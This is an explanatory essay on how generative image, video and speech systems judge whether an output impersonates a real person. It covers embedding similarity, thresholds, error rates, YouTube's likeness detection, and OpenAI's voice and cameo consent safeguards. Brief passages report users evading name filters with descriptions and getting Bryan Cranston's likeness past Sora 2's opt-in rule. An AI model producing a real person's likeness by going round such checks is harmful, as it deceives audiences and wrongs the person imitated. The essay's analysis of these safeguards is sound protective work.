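# How a generative model should judge whether its output impersonates a real person

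## What it means for an AI output to impersonate someone

The text, pictures, sound or video that a generative model produces can carry a real person's likeness, meaning the features of voice, face or manner by which others recognise that person. In the broadest sense, an output impersonates someone when it presents itself as a specific real person, living or dead, or when people would take it for that person. People disagree about whether anything more, such as a lie, a missing permission or a bad motive, has to be present before a system should step in.

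The dispute matters in practice because software usually has to make the decision. A company with a popular speech or image model can't have staff check every output, so it needs a rule that a machine can apply. That rule has to stop forged phone calls without getting in the way of film-making, history lessons and psychology experiments, all of which *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) counts among the honest uses of the technology.

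### Resemblance, recognition, claim and deceit

Resemblance comes in degrees, and there is a great deal of it about. A synthetic voice modelled on nobody in particular will still sound close to many real people. Olteanu, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *AI Automatons*, a study of systems that imitate humans, pull apart two properties here. Fidelity is how faithfully a system copies a trait. Specificity is how far the trait belongs to one person and could identify them. A flawless North American accent has high fidelity and almost no specificity. (They treat the gap between a generic female voice and that of the actress Scarlett Johansson as one of fidelity, though it seems to be at least as much one of specificity.)

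A person is recognisable when somebody who knows them, or knows of them, can pick them out. Close resemblance helps but isn't necessary, as caricatures show. Words alone may be enough. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a text-chat game in which a player had to tell a friend from someone pretending to be that friend. The 30 players relied on writing style, personality and biographical facts. In a later version, a chatbot built on ten years of one researcher's private messages competed with the researcher's friends to imitate the researcher. Judges who knew the researcher, and had only text to go on, picked the chatbot in 7 rounds out of 10, though ten rounds are too few to rule out luck.

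An output can claim to be a real person without resembling them, through a signature, a caption or a sentence in the first person. Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *NAMESAKES* that when a prompt contains a name an image model doesn't know, the model often makes up a plausible face. Captioning such a picture with the name of an obscure real person presents it as a picture of someone it doesn't resemble.

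An output deceives when someone in its audience comes to believe something false. An unlabelled recording can deceive thousands of people without stating who is speaking, whereas a recognisable parody need not deceive anyone.

Of 659 research papers in which Liu and colleagues found a definition of "deepfake", 94.7% included deception in the definition and only 16.7% covered any use without it. People who start from that word will tend to assume that any likeness is meant to deceive. By contrast, the U.S. Senate bill *Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe Act of 2026*, introduced in May 2026, defines a digital replica as highly realistic and "readily identifiable" as an individual, and leaves deception out of the definition.

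### How a likeness gets into an output

An output most obviously imitates a real person when a user asks for that person by name or uploads a photograph or recording of them. A user can also describe someone without naming them. Sometimes the output resembles a real person without anyone intending it.

In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony AI gave fourteen image models 1,809 prompts that named or described 201 celebrities, fictional characters and logos (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). Recognisable content appeared for about 50% of the prompts that contained a name and 27 to 28% of those that only gave a description, counting refusals as no appearance. These averages cover all the categories, and celebrities had the lowest rates. Vague descriptions may be part of the reason. A language model wrote them, and it described the actor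 Daniel Craig as a tall, lean man with short dark hair, blue eyes and a strong jaw, which fits many men.

In that test, Hoag and colleagues used the same descriptive prompts to represent both a user who has nobody in mind and a user who avoids the name to get past a filter. A system that has only the text can't tell these two users apart.

Unintended likenesses are rarer but well documented. Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, typed "blue Unisex T-Shirt" into Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 image model, and got the face of a real individual. They trace such results to print-on-demand shops, which paste each new design onto the same stock photograph. The training data therefore probably held many near-copies of one picture, each with a similar product name, and the model learned to associate the product with the whole photograph,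 including the person wearing it. Of the 108 product phrases they tried, 43 produced at least one such picture, though many showed only objects. The effect is weaker in newer models. Unintended likenesses also occur in speech. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports that testers occasionally heard the model continue speaking in an imitation of the user's voice.

### Where a system can step in

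*IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026) surveys protective methods for image models. It groups them by whether they control what material gets exposed, constrain what a model generates, or establish responsibility afterwards, and argues that the problem can't be reduced to any one stage. For likenesses, dividing the stages a little more finely is useful because each offers different information.

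A request check can refuse a prompt before the model generates anything, based on the user's words, the earlier conversation and any purpose the user gives. But it has no output to examine, the stated purpose may be false, and hundreds of people may share a name. Users can also get past it more easily by describing a person than by naming them. The three strictest models that Hoag and colleagues tested refused about 80% of prompts that named a person, two to five times their refusal rate for prompts that described one.

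An uploaded photograph or recording gives the system a sample of a person that it can compare with its output. Even a short recording can be enough. The speaker-tagging system in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) registers a speaker from 12 to 60 seconds of speech. But the file doesn't reliably show who is in it or whether that person agreed, so the system can't rely on the file alone to tell whether a recording is of the user or the user's neighbour.

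A model's weights, the numbers set by training, determine whose likeness it can produce unaided. Developers can keep people out of the training data, or they can try unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it can no longer reproduce a chosen person's likeness. To find out which people a model has memorised, Alper and colleagues asked four image models for four pictures each of 1,269 public figures and of invented near-namesakes ("Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster). A memorised name tended to give the same face every time, while an unfamiliar one gave different faces. By also comparing the faces that different names produced, they could tell real names from altered ones with 72 to 79% accuracy, depending on the model, without any photograph of the real person. Some errors were unavoidable because many of the real names were too obscure for a model to have memorised. However,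 weights contain nothing about a given user's purpose or permission, so removing a politician's likeness from them affects satirists as well as forgers, and it may do little about a face that a user uploads.

An output check can examine what people will see or hear, including a likeness that nobody requested, but it needs a reference to compare the output with. *EDGE-Shield* (2026) describes a filter that compares a picture with stored reference images while the model is still generating it; the larger of its two test collections held 200 faces. Such a filter does not protect people whose images are not in its collection. A picture also does not show whether the person gave permission, and the check cannot account for a caption that someone adds later or a label that someone crops out.

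The caption, the channel and the audience are known only once the output is released. The Senate bill attaches liability at this stage, to anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public, and also to anyone who distributes a product designed mainly to make such replicas. But the company behind the model may never learn of the release, since a forged call to a single household, for example, doesn't pass through any publishing platform.

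### Scores, thresholds and errors

Checks that compare voices or faces by machine rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a trained network computes from a recording, picture or text so that items from the same person lie close together. A similarity score expresses how close two embeddings are. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

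Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Each list represents an arrow in space, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of those arrows. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards agency, uses phone unlocking as its example. The owner enrols a finger or face, and the phone stores a mathematical summary. At each later attempt, the phone computes a new summary, scores it against the stored one, and opens if the score is above a threshold. This is a one-to-one check, because there is a single expected person. Police who run a fingerprint through a database make a one-to-many search. A generative system could do either, comparing its speech with the one voice it is supposed to use or with every voice on a protected list. Each voice added to the list increases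 the chance that a harmless output matches someone by accident.

Two error rates describe such a system. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of one person with themselves that score below it. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so neither rate means much without the other. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (Ahmed and Imtiaz, 2026) tested several widely used programs at a threshold that allowed a false match rate of one in 1,000. ECAPA-TDNN, which compares voices, accepted 94.9% of same-speaker pairs, while the x-vector, an older voice program, accepted only 45.3%. ArcFace, which compares faces, accepted 92.2% of same-face pairs.

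Suppose a speech service produces 100,000 clips, 100 of them in the voice of one protected singer, and checks every clip against that singer with ECAPA-TDNN at the same threshold. This example assumes that the published error rates, which come from recordings of real people, also apply to synthetic speech. The check flags about 95 of the 100 clips in the singer's voice and about 100 of the other 99,900. Recall, the share of clips deserving a flag that got one, is 95%. Precision, the share of flagged clips that were rightly flagged, is 95 out of 195, or 49%. If only ten clips were in the singer's voice, precision would drop to about 9% with the same software, because even a very low false match rate produces mostly false alarms when the target is rare.

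The example also assumes that every clip in the singer's voice should be flagged, but the singer may have ordered forty of them. Precision and recall can't be calculated until somebody decides what counts as impersonation, and a better voice-matching program doesn't settle that. It may not even measure resemblance as people hear it. In *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found almost no relation, across 35 trained voice models, between a model's accuracy at verifying speakers and its agreement with listeners about how alike two different speakers sound.

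### Four cases and four views

Four cases will serve to test the competing rules.

A user names a serving politician and asks for audio of them reading a public announcement. The announcement is false, and the politician knows nothing about it.

(b) A company hires an actor and, with the actor's agreement, builds a synthetic voice from their recordings. Many listeners think the voice is a famous star's.

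(c) A patient who has lost his voice uploads old recordings of himself and asks for a synthetic voice that sounds the way he used to.

(d) A user asks for a video, clearly labeled as a parody, of a head of state giving an absurd speech.

Some of these closely resemble real cases. *U.S. Copyright Office Recommends the Creation of a Federal Right* (Chauvet, 2024) mentions automated phone calls that impersonated political candidates, and *Copyright and artificial intelligence part 1* (Newstex) cites the country singer Randy Travis, who used AI to make new music after a stroke.

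Olteanu and colleagues call the person a system imitates the "target", the person who uses the system directly the "interactor", and someone who only watches or listens a "spectator". The views differ largely in which of these people they put first.

- Those who judge by measured resemblance look at the output itself, and hold that it impersonates someone when its similarity score against a sample of that person passes a threshold.
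- Those who judge by consent put the target first, and hold that an output impersonates someone when it uses the likeness of a person who has not agreed to that use.
- Those who judge by the request put the interactor first, and hold that impersonation occurs when the user's words and uploads amount to an attempt to produce a particular person.
- Those who judge by recognition and effect put the spectators first, and hold that an output impersonates someone when its likely audience would recognise that person in it and would be misled, or would think worse of the person, as a result.

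## Comparing the output with the voices and faces of known people

A service that judges impersonation by measuring resemblance needs little more than a sample of the person's voice or face to compare with the output. The comparison doesn't depend on why the user asked or where the file will end up. If a user describes a country singer without naming one, the service makes the same comparison whether or not the user is trying to evade a name filter.

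The comparison can also catch likenesses that nobody requested, such as GPT-4o's occasional imitations of its user or the real face that came with a blue T-shirt. A program also gives the same score each time it compares the same two files, whereas two reviewers may disagree about whether a request sounded malicious. Outsiders can measure how often the program is wrong.

A supporter of this view can add that forgers will find the check hard to evade. They can easily reword a prompt, but a forged phone call works only if it sounds like the person, and a voice distorted enough to escape the comparison may no longer fool the person's family. This argument assumes that the program and the family respond to the same features of a voice. Chen and colleagues found a weak link between verification accuracy and listeners' judgements, which gives some reason to doubt that assumption.

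### From a recording to a decision

*ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques, Thienpondt and Demuynck, 2020) introduced a voice program of the same name that is still a common baseline. To enrol a person, the program first cuts a recording of their voice into 25-millisecond slices, starting a new slice every 10 milliseconds, and describes each slice with 80 numbers that summarise how its energy is spread over low and high frequencies. A neural network then detects patterns across neighbouring slices.

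Recordings differ in length, so the network condenses the slices into averages and standard deviations, giving more weight to the slices that reveal most about the speaker. It sets these weights separately for each feature because the distinctive parts of someone's vowels and consonants occur at different moments. A final layer reduces the result to an embedding of 192 numbers.

The network learns to do this by first learning to identify a fixed set of speakers. Desplanques and colleagues trained it on two-second clips from 5,994 people, and added noise, echo, compression or tempo changes to some of the clips. Developers then remove the part that identifies speakers and keep the layer beneath it, because the numbers that layer produces to distinguish several thousand people tend to distinguish strangers as well.

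To check a generated clip, the service computes its embedding in the same way and takes the cosine between that embedding and the known person's. Desplanques and colleagues also correct for voices that resemble many others. They score the recordings against 1,000 other speakers and express the original score relative to those results, so a voice like this needs a higher raw score to count as a match. The service then compares the corrected score with the threshold.

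Face comparison starts with an extra step, because a tilted or distant face would otherwise look like a different one. *FaceKit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a toolkit for studying rare genetic diseases from photographs, describes a typical sequence. Software finds the face and five landmarks on it, rotates, scales and shifts the picture until the landmarks sit in standard positions, then crops the result to 112 by 112 pixels. ArcFace turns the crop into an embedding, and the program reports the cosine distance between this embedding and another. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so small distances mean similar faces.

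Developers train face and voice programs with much the same objective, which requires the right person to score higher than anyone else by a set margin. But they have far more faces than voices to train on. *Sparsity-Inducing Divergence Losses for Biometric Verification* (2026), for example, used data from about two million people to train its face programs and from 5,994 to train its voice programs.

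### How often voice comparison goes wrong

Researchers usually summarise a program's accuracy by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. On a standard collection of celebrity clips from YouTube, *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) gives 8.8% for the i-vector, an older method, and 0.8% for ECAPA-TDNN. *ReDimNet2+* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.35% for a newer program on that collection with only four seconds of speech, against 0.88% for a small version of ECAPA-TDNN under the same conditions.

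These low figures depend heavily on the recordings. When Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the same ECAPA-TDNN model on several collections of recordings in *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood*, its error rate was twenty times as high on the hardest collection as on the easiest.

| Program | Recordings | Equal error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
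| ECAPA-TDNN | Celebrity clips from YouTube (VoxCeleb1-O) | 0.91% | Kim and colleagues |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Test set of a 2023 speaker recognition contest (VoxSRC23) | 5.64% | Kim and colleagues |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Distant microphones in noisy rooms (VOiCES) | 6.50% | Kim and colleagues |
| ECAPA-TDNN | Mandarin web video of many genres (CN-Celeb) | 18.28% | Kim and colleagues |
| ReDimNet2+ | Celebrity clips, four seconds each | 0.35% | Borodin and colleagues |
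| ReDimNet2+ | The same, but different speakers always share gender and nationality | 1.06% | Borodin and colleagues |
| ReDimNet2+ | Celebrity clips under 26 kinds of noise, filtering and compression | 1.99% | Borodin and colleagues |

A working service might do worse than the table suggests. To calculate an equal error rate, testers look at the scores for each collection and find the threshold at which the two error rates are equal. A service has to choose its threshold before it knows what recordings it will receive.

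The pairs that share gender and nationality are probably the best guide to how well a system would check generated speech, because such a check will involve many of them. For example, a user who asks for an older American newsreader with a deep voice will get a voice that matches the gender and nationality of real newsreaders on a protected list. The error rate of ReDimNet2+ triples on these pairs but stays near 1%.

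Short clips may also increase errors. Borodin and colleagues started from a program called ReDimNet2, whose developers reported an error rate of 0.29% on full recordings. Borodin and colleagues measured 1.60% when they gave the public version four-second windows, though they couldn't isolate how much of the difference came from length. They then retrained the program on 63,934 speakers, partly with speech they had deliberately degraded, and finished with longer clips. The error rate on degraded speech fell from 7.21% to the 1.99% in the table, so developers can reduce such errors somewhat if they know which conditions to expect.

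### Setting a threshold against real strangers

*FaceKit* gives a useful example of how to choose a threshold for faces, although it isn't about impersonation. Chen, Wang and colleagues had trained an image model on photographs of patients, mostly children, with rare diseases. Before releasing it, they wanted to know whether the images it generated would reveal any patient's identity. The usual thresholds were of little help because face-recognition programs tell these children apart less reliably than they do adults.

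They therefore trained a second copy of the model on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients and held out 957 photographs of 661 other patients. They measured the distance from each held-out photograph to the nearest training photograph of someone with the same disease. Because the patients were different, any apparent match had to be a coincidence. They set the threshold at the distance that 1% of the held-out photographs fell below, so the check wrongly reports a match for 1% of real photographs. For ArcFace, the threshold was 0.32.

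Chen, Wang and colleagues then generated 4,785 faces and applied the same threshold to the 4,746 that the software could detect. ArcFace flagged 0.17% of these, or about eight pictures. Two other face recognition programs, AdaFace and LVFace, flagged 0.13% and 0.15% at their own 1% thresholds. When the researchers loosened the thresholds to 5%, the three programs flagged between 2.8% and 3.4%. The generated faces matched the training patients less often than photographs of unrelated patients did.

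A generative service could calibrate the threshold for a protected list in the same way. It would run the voices or faces of many real people who aren't on the list through the check, and adjust the threshold until it flagged a tolerable share of them. It would have to repeat this whenever the list grew.

It would also have to start again after changing the program that computes the embeddings. At the 1% setting, the thresholds were 0.32 for ArcFace, 0.31 for AdaFace and 0.50 for LVFace. Each program learns a different arrangement of faces, so distances aren't comparable across programs. Using LVFace's 0.50 threshold with ArcFace would falsely accept slightly more than 10% of the real photographs, because ArcFace reaches 10% at 0.498. ArcFace's 0.32 threshold is also specific to this search, in which each face had many chances to find a near neighbour among patients with the same disease.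 A one-to-one check with the same false match rate could use a looser threshold.

The shift from real to synthetic samples is harder to correct for. The threshold that accepted 1% of real photographs accepted 0.17% of generated ones, which may be because the generator hadn't copied anyone. But Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that the face programs separate real images from generated ones. For 90% to 94% of images, the nearest other image was of the same kind, where 50% would mean that the programs couldn't separate the two. If synthetic faces are some distance from all photographs, a convincing fake of a real person might score lower against that person's photographs than a new photograph of them would. A threshold tuned on photographs would then miss some fakes.

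*FaceKit* can't show how many deliberate fakes the check would catch, because nobody had asked its generator to imitate a particular person, and the generator is based on StyleGAN3, a design from 2021. A service could measure this for its own model by making fakes of volunteers and running the check on them.

The service must also use a measure that can tell one person from another. When Chen, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with LPIPS, a measure of general visual similarity, 8.6% of the synthetic pictures fell within the 5% threshold. LPIPS is sensitive to lighting, texture and pose, and it barely distinguishes two photographs of one patient from photographs of two different patients. The extra flags came from the general look of the training photographs and had little to do with whose face was in them.

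### When a score justifies a block

Fixing the threshold by false matches alone leaves out what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose the service can estimate the probability p that an output carries a protected person's likeness. Let B be the cost of a wrong block and M the cost of a miss. If the service blocks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × B. If it lets the output through, its expected cost is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when

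p × M > (1 − p) × B

and, after rearranging, when

p > B / (B + M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrong block, the service should block whenever p is above 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

To convert a cosine into the probability of a match, the service has to know how often scores of that size occur among pairs from the same person and how often they occur among pairs from different people. The first frequency divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Using Bayes' rule, the service multiplies the odds of a match before the comparison by this ratio to get the odds afterwards.

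Suppose a score is 100 times more likely if the output matches the protected voice than if it doesn't. If one output in 1,000 carries that voice, the odds of a match are 1 to 999 before the comparison and 100 to 999 after it. That is a probability of about 9%, so the service lets the clip through. But suppose the user asked for the person by name, which made a match as likely as not before the comparison. The same score then raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 100 to 1, or about 99%, and the service blocks the clip.

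Without a name, the service should block only if the score is more than 111 times likelier under a match than under a non-match. With a name, it should block unless the score is at least nine times likelier under a non-match. A single threshold for both situations would be badly wrong in at least one of them.

Speaker-recognition researchers have used a version of this reasoning for years. Desplanques and colleagues also rated ECAPA-TDNN by a weighted average of its errors, assuming that one comparison in 100 is a true match and that false matches and missed matches are equally bad. Accepting a match is then justified only if the score is at least 99 times as likely for a true match as for a non-match. Kim and colleagues assumed one true match in 20, which would lower the required ratio to 19 if both errors were equally bad.

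The weight given to each kind of error can decide a close case. In the example without a name, treating a miss as eleven times as bad as a wrong block, instead of nine, would lower the cut-off to 8.3%, and the service would block the clip. Measuring voices cannot show which ratio is right, and the right ratio presumably differs between a forged call to a bank and a birthday joke.

The even odds in the second example also came from the user's words. A supporter of measured resemblance who adopts the rule therefore considers the request after all, but only as evidence of what the output contains, not to judge the user's motive.

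### YouTube's search for enrolled faces

YouTube already runs this kind of search on uploaded videos, rather than on the output of a single generator. According to YouTube, an adult who wants protection submits a government ID and a short video selfie. The company builds a face template from the selfie and the person's own uploads, then scans each new video once for enrolled faces. It doesn't scan older videos (Rijo, 2026, *Likeness detection*).

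YouTube's likeness detection tool reached creators in the company's revenue-sharing programme in October 2025. In March 2026 YouTube added a pilot group of officials, candidates and journalists but declined to name them, according to Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026). Celebrities could join from April, with or without a channel, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026). In May the company began opening the tool to almost everyone over 18, though not in every country, according to Android Authority's *YouTube will now help you catch AI clones of yourself* (2026). By July TikTok was testing a similar tool, according to Priyadarshini's *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (2026).

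YouTube added voices to its likeness detection after faces, but reports differ on when. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) described voice matching in September as an extra layer to make matches more accurate, while *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) described it as still to come. On 4 December 2026, YouTube began rolling out a search for synthetic versions of participating artists' singing voices, as announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026). An artist can ask YouTube to remove a match or leave it up.

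After a face match, the enrolled person reviews the video and may file a privacy complaint, file a copyright complaint if the video reuses their own footage, or take no action. The match alone doesn't take the video down. Some matches turn out to be genuine footage, because a face template can show who is in a video but not how it was made.

Since August 2026, the person or a representative can also make a likeness claim, which can block the video completely. PPC Land's *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026) lists the grounds on which an uploader can contest one:

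- the person gave explicit consent;
- the video is parody or satire, or serves the public interest;
- nobody altered the footage or made it with AI;
- the person doesn't appear in the video.

Only the last of these is about resemblance. The other three depend on facts that a similarity score doesn't contain, so YouTube in effect uses the score to find candidates and other means to decide the rest. The announcement didn't include the share of disputes that succeed, so it is hard to judge how accurate those decisions are. A speech or image generator would struggle to copy this arrangement because its users expect a result within seconds, which leaves no time for the person whose likeness is at issue to look at each match.

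### Storing biometrics in order to protect people

The strongest objection to all this is the risk to privacy. To protect someone from forged calls, a company must hold a template that can pick that person out of many recordings. If a thief steals the template, the person can't replace it as they could a password. A company with millions of templates could also use them for surveillance, or a government could order it to.

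AI developers have treated the ability to recognize people as dangerous in itself. In its 2024 account of GPT-4o, OpenAI listed speaker identification as a risk because it could violate the privacy of private individuals and enable surveillance. It trained the model to refuse to name people from their voices, and correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. The model was still supposed to answer when the words themselves identified someone. For example, it should name Abraham Lincoln when a stranger reads out "four score and seven years ago". It answered correctly in 83% of those tests, up from 70%, and wrongly refused in the rest.

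A voice check for impersonation has to identify people by their voices, which OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to do. Developers can reduce this conflict by putting the comparison in a separate program that returns only "block" or "allow". But if a user uploads a recording of an unknown speaker and asks for a copy of the voice, a refusal still reveals that the speaker is probably on the protected list. If the refusal also named the person, the user would learn who the speaker is.

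Defenders of the approach reply that enrolment is voluntary. YouTube's tool can identify only people who have signed up. They can leave at any time, and the company then deletes their template. Otherwise it keeps the template for up to three years after they last signed in. They choose separately whether to let the company use their face and voice templates to improve its detection models.

That is a good answer for the people who enrol. It is weaker for everyone else in the videos, because the software has to scan every face, including children's, to find the enrolled ones. YouTube discards the other scans immediately, but it justifies making them by its "legitimate interests" rather than by those people's consent.

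Voluntary enrolment also limits who is protected. YouTube's scheme excludes anyone under 18 and adults without a government ID, and people who don't trust the company with their face must search for fakes themselves. A generative service that depended on a similar list would leave the same people exposed. It could add more people by collecting public recordings without asking, but it could then no longer defend the list on the grounds that everyone on it had consented.

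### The four cases under this view

The politician's false announcement is the easiest of the four. The user gave the politician's name, so a fairly modest score is enough for the service to block the clip, as long as it has the politician's voice on file. It would also block a true announcement that the politician had commissioned, since neither the truth of the words nor permission to use the voice changes the score.

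The verdict on the hired actor's synthetic voice depends on whose recordings the service compares it with. It should match the actor's voice, which is what the contract was for. If the famous star is on the protected list and the synthetic voice is also similar enough to the star's recordings to pass the threshold, the service blocks it, and the actor loses work over a natural resemblance. Many listeners hear the star in the voice, which makes this outcome more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

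The patient who has lost his voice gets the worst result. A good synthetic voice will match his old recordings, as he wants, so the service will block him if he once enrolled his voice as a precaution against fraud, but let him go ahead if he never did. A supporter could add an exception for users who prove that an enrolled voice is theirs, but that exception would depend on who is asking and what they have agreed to.

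The service blocks the parody of the head of state because a good imitation scores high, the user named the target, and the comparison covers only the face and voice, not the label on the video. On YouTube, the maker could at least dispute a claim on the ground of parody, but a generator that relied on the score alone would have no basis for considering the dispute.

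## Allowing only voices and faces whose owners have agreed

A service that judges by consent needs a list of people who agreed to be copied, which is much shorter than a list of everyone who might be copied against their will. The simplest version offers a few voices recorded by people who signed a contract and blocks every other voice. A schoolteacher who has never heard of the service gets the same protection as a film star, because neither is on the approved list. The service also doesn't need to store a template of the teacher's voice, which removes much of the privacy problem of keeping lists of protected people.

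### One comparison instead of thousands

The false alarms of a one-to-many search grow quickly with the list. If each comparison has a false match rate f, the list holds N protected voices, and the comparisons are independent, then the chance that a harmless clip matches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If the false match rate per comparison, f, is one in 1,000, the chance of a false match is 0.1% for a single voice and 63% for a list of 1,000. Real voices resemble each other in clusters, so the true figure for the list would be somewhat lower. To keep the chance at 0.1% with 1,000 voices, the service would need a false match rate of about one in a million per comparison, and a threshold that strict would miss more of the real imitations.

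A service that knows which voice its output should have can make a one-to-one check against that voice, so the number of other people in the world doesn't matter. The effects of the two kinds of error are also reversed. A false match now lets the wrong voice through, and a false non-match interrupts a speaker who had permission. In Ahmed and Imtiaz's test, ECAPA-TDNN wrongly rejected about one same-speaker pair in twenty. A synthetic preset voice probably varies less between recordings than a human voice does, so a service might do better than that.

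This approach depends on the system having one expected voice, as a voice assistant does. A video generator can invent a crowd of passers-by, so a face that matches none of the people who agreed might belong to nobody or to a well-known actor.

### GPT-4o and the tester's voice

The best-documented consent check for speech is the one OpenAI built for GPT-4o in 2024, after the model had occasionally imitated its users. In one test recording, the model suddenly says "No!" and then continues its sentence in a voice much like the tester's. OpenAI linked some of these incidents to short, often inaudible user messages, which the app tended to record when someone coughed or used the phone hands-free while driving. A list of protected celebrities would have done little to prevent this, because a tester is unlikely to be on one.

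OpenAI's first response was to train the model. It put a sample of the chosen preset voice in the system message, which holds the company's own instructions to the model. In all the audio for this later stage of training, the ideal reply was spoken in that voice, so the model learned to take its voice from the system message, whatever the user sounded like.

Training didn't remove the fault completely, so OpenAI added a separate classifier that checked the speech as the model produced it. If the voice didn't match the chosen preset, the system blocked the output and ended the conversation. The check was one-to-one, so even another approved voice counted as a mismatch. It had to run during the reply because GPT-4o answered in about a third of a second on average, and waiting for a complete reply would have slowed the response.

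OpenAI tested the classifier on clips in other preset voices, clips in which the model had copied a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. Recall was 1.0 in English and in a sample of roughly the 20 most-spoken languages. Precision was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in the other languages.

A recall of 1.0 is stronger evidence when the test is larger. If the system caught all of 300 deviations, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%. OpenAI also claimed the perfect score only for "meaningful" deviations, so someone had to decide which ones were meaningful.

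The precision figure is harder still to carry over to real use, because OpenAI didn't publish the mix of the test set. With perfect recall, a precision of 0.96 means about 4.2 false alarms for every 100 real deviations. What that implies for ordinary conversations depends on how many of them the test contained:

| Assumed mix of the test set | False alarms per normal conversation | False alarms per real deviation, if one live conversation in 10,000 deviates |
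|---|---|---|
| One normal conversation per deviation | 4.2% | about 417 |
| 99 normal conversations per deviation | 0.042% | about 4 |

Both rows fit the published figures equally well but differ by a factor of about a hundred, so we can't calculate the live false-alarm rate from a precision of 0.96 alone.

OpenAI acknowledged that the system cut off more non-English conversations than it needed to. A gap of one percentage point in precision looks too small to explain a noticeable problem, but the non-English figure pools many languages. OpenAI noted that performance varies among them, so precision for a few may have been much lower than 0.95.

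### Preset voices since GPT-4o

OpenAI (2025) also wrote the restriction into its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. The 27 October 2025 version required an assistant that can speak to use only the preset voice selected by the user or developer. The assistant could change its tone or pace, but only as much as a human could modulate their voice. The rule had "System" authority, which ranks above the instructions of developers and users, so neither could waive it.

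The allowance for modulation permits more than it appears to. A skilled impressionist can sound like a dozen politicians while staying within the range of a human voice. A model could likewise do impressions while following the wording exactly, and only a separate check on the sound would prevent it.

According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026 and retired some sections, so the 2025 wording is best treated as the rule that applied in 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

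ChatGPT still follows the same principle. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and GPT-Live has handled spoken conversations since July. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes nine predefined voices and safeguards against imitating a real person. At the end of July, OpenAI began adding an inaudible watermark to the audio so that its verification tool can recognise it later.

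Testers tried to make GPT-Live impersonate people with the outer safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that the model complied with policy on voice cloning "by default", but it gives no error rates to compare with GPT-4o's. The design may have helped, because GPT-Live listens and speaks continuously instead of taking turns, and OpenAI had linked some of the earlier imitations to stray or broken turns.

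### Sora 2 and Bryan Cranston

OpenAI tried to extend the consent rule to faces when it launched Sora 2, a video model with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Living people could opt in by recording a short video of themselves, which OpenAI called a cameo, and then choose who else could put them into videos. Users weren't supposed to be able to make videos of anyone who hadn't opted in.

Users nevertheless managed to make videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who hadn't opted in. Cranston took the matter to the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025 he, the union, OpenAI and several organisations of talent agents issued a joint statement. In it, OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards for people who don't opt in, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. OpenAI hardly changed the policy, which had required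 an opt-in from the start, because the failure was in enforcement.

Enforcement was bound to be harder here than in a voice assistant, because Sora also generated invented people and so couldn't block every face that didn't match a cameo. To keep Cranston out, the system had to detect either a request for him or his face in the result, and both checks required specifying whom to look for. An open-ended generator with a consent rule must therefore either return to the one-to-many search or rely on the user's words.

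Sora required consent to depict living people but at first let users depict historical figures, who can't consent, without asking anyone. After some users made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI paused depictions of him in mid-October 2025 at his estate's request. It still allowed depictions of other dead people by default, citing the free-speech interest in showing historical figures, but let representatives of recently deceased public figures request an exclusion. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was closing the Sora app.

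### Proving that a speaker agreed

When a business wants its own voice instead of a preset, the service has to find out whether the person in the recording agreed. OpenAI's developer guide describes a two-part procedure, open only to customers the company has approved. The speaker first reads out a fixed statement in one of 16 languages. The English one begins "I am the owner of this voice and I consent", and the upload fails if the speaker departs from the script. The customer then supplies a sample of up to 60 seconds for the model to copy. If the voices in the two recordings don't match, the system rejects the request.

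This is another one-to-one check, and it stops the easiest abuse, because someone who has only downloaded a politician's speeches doesn't have a recording of the politician reading the statement.

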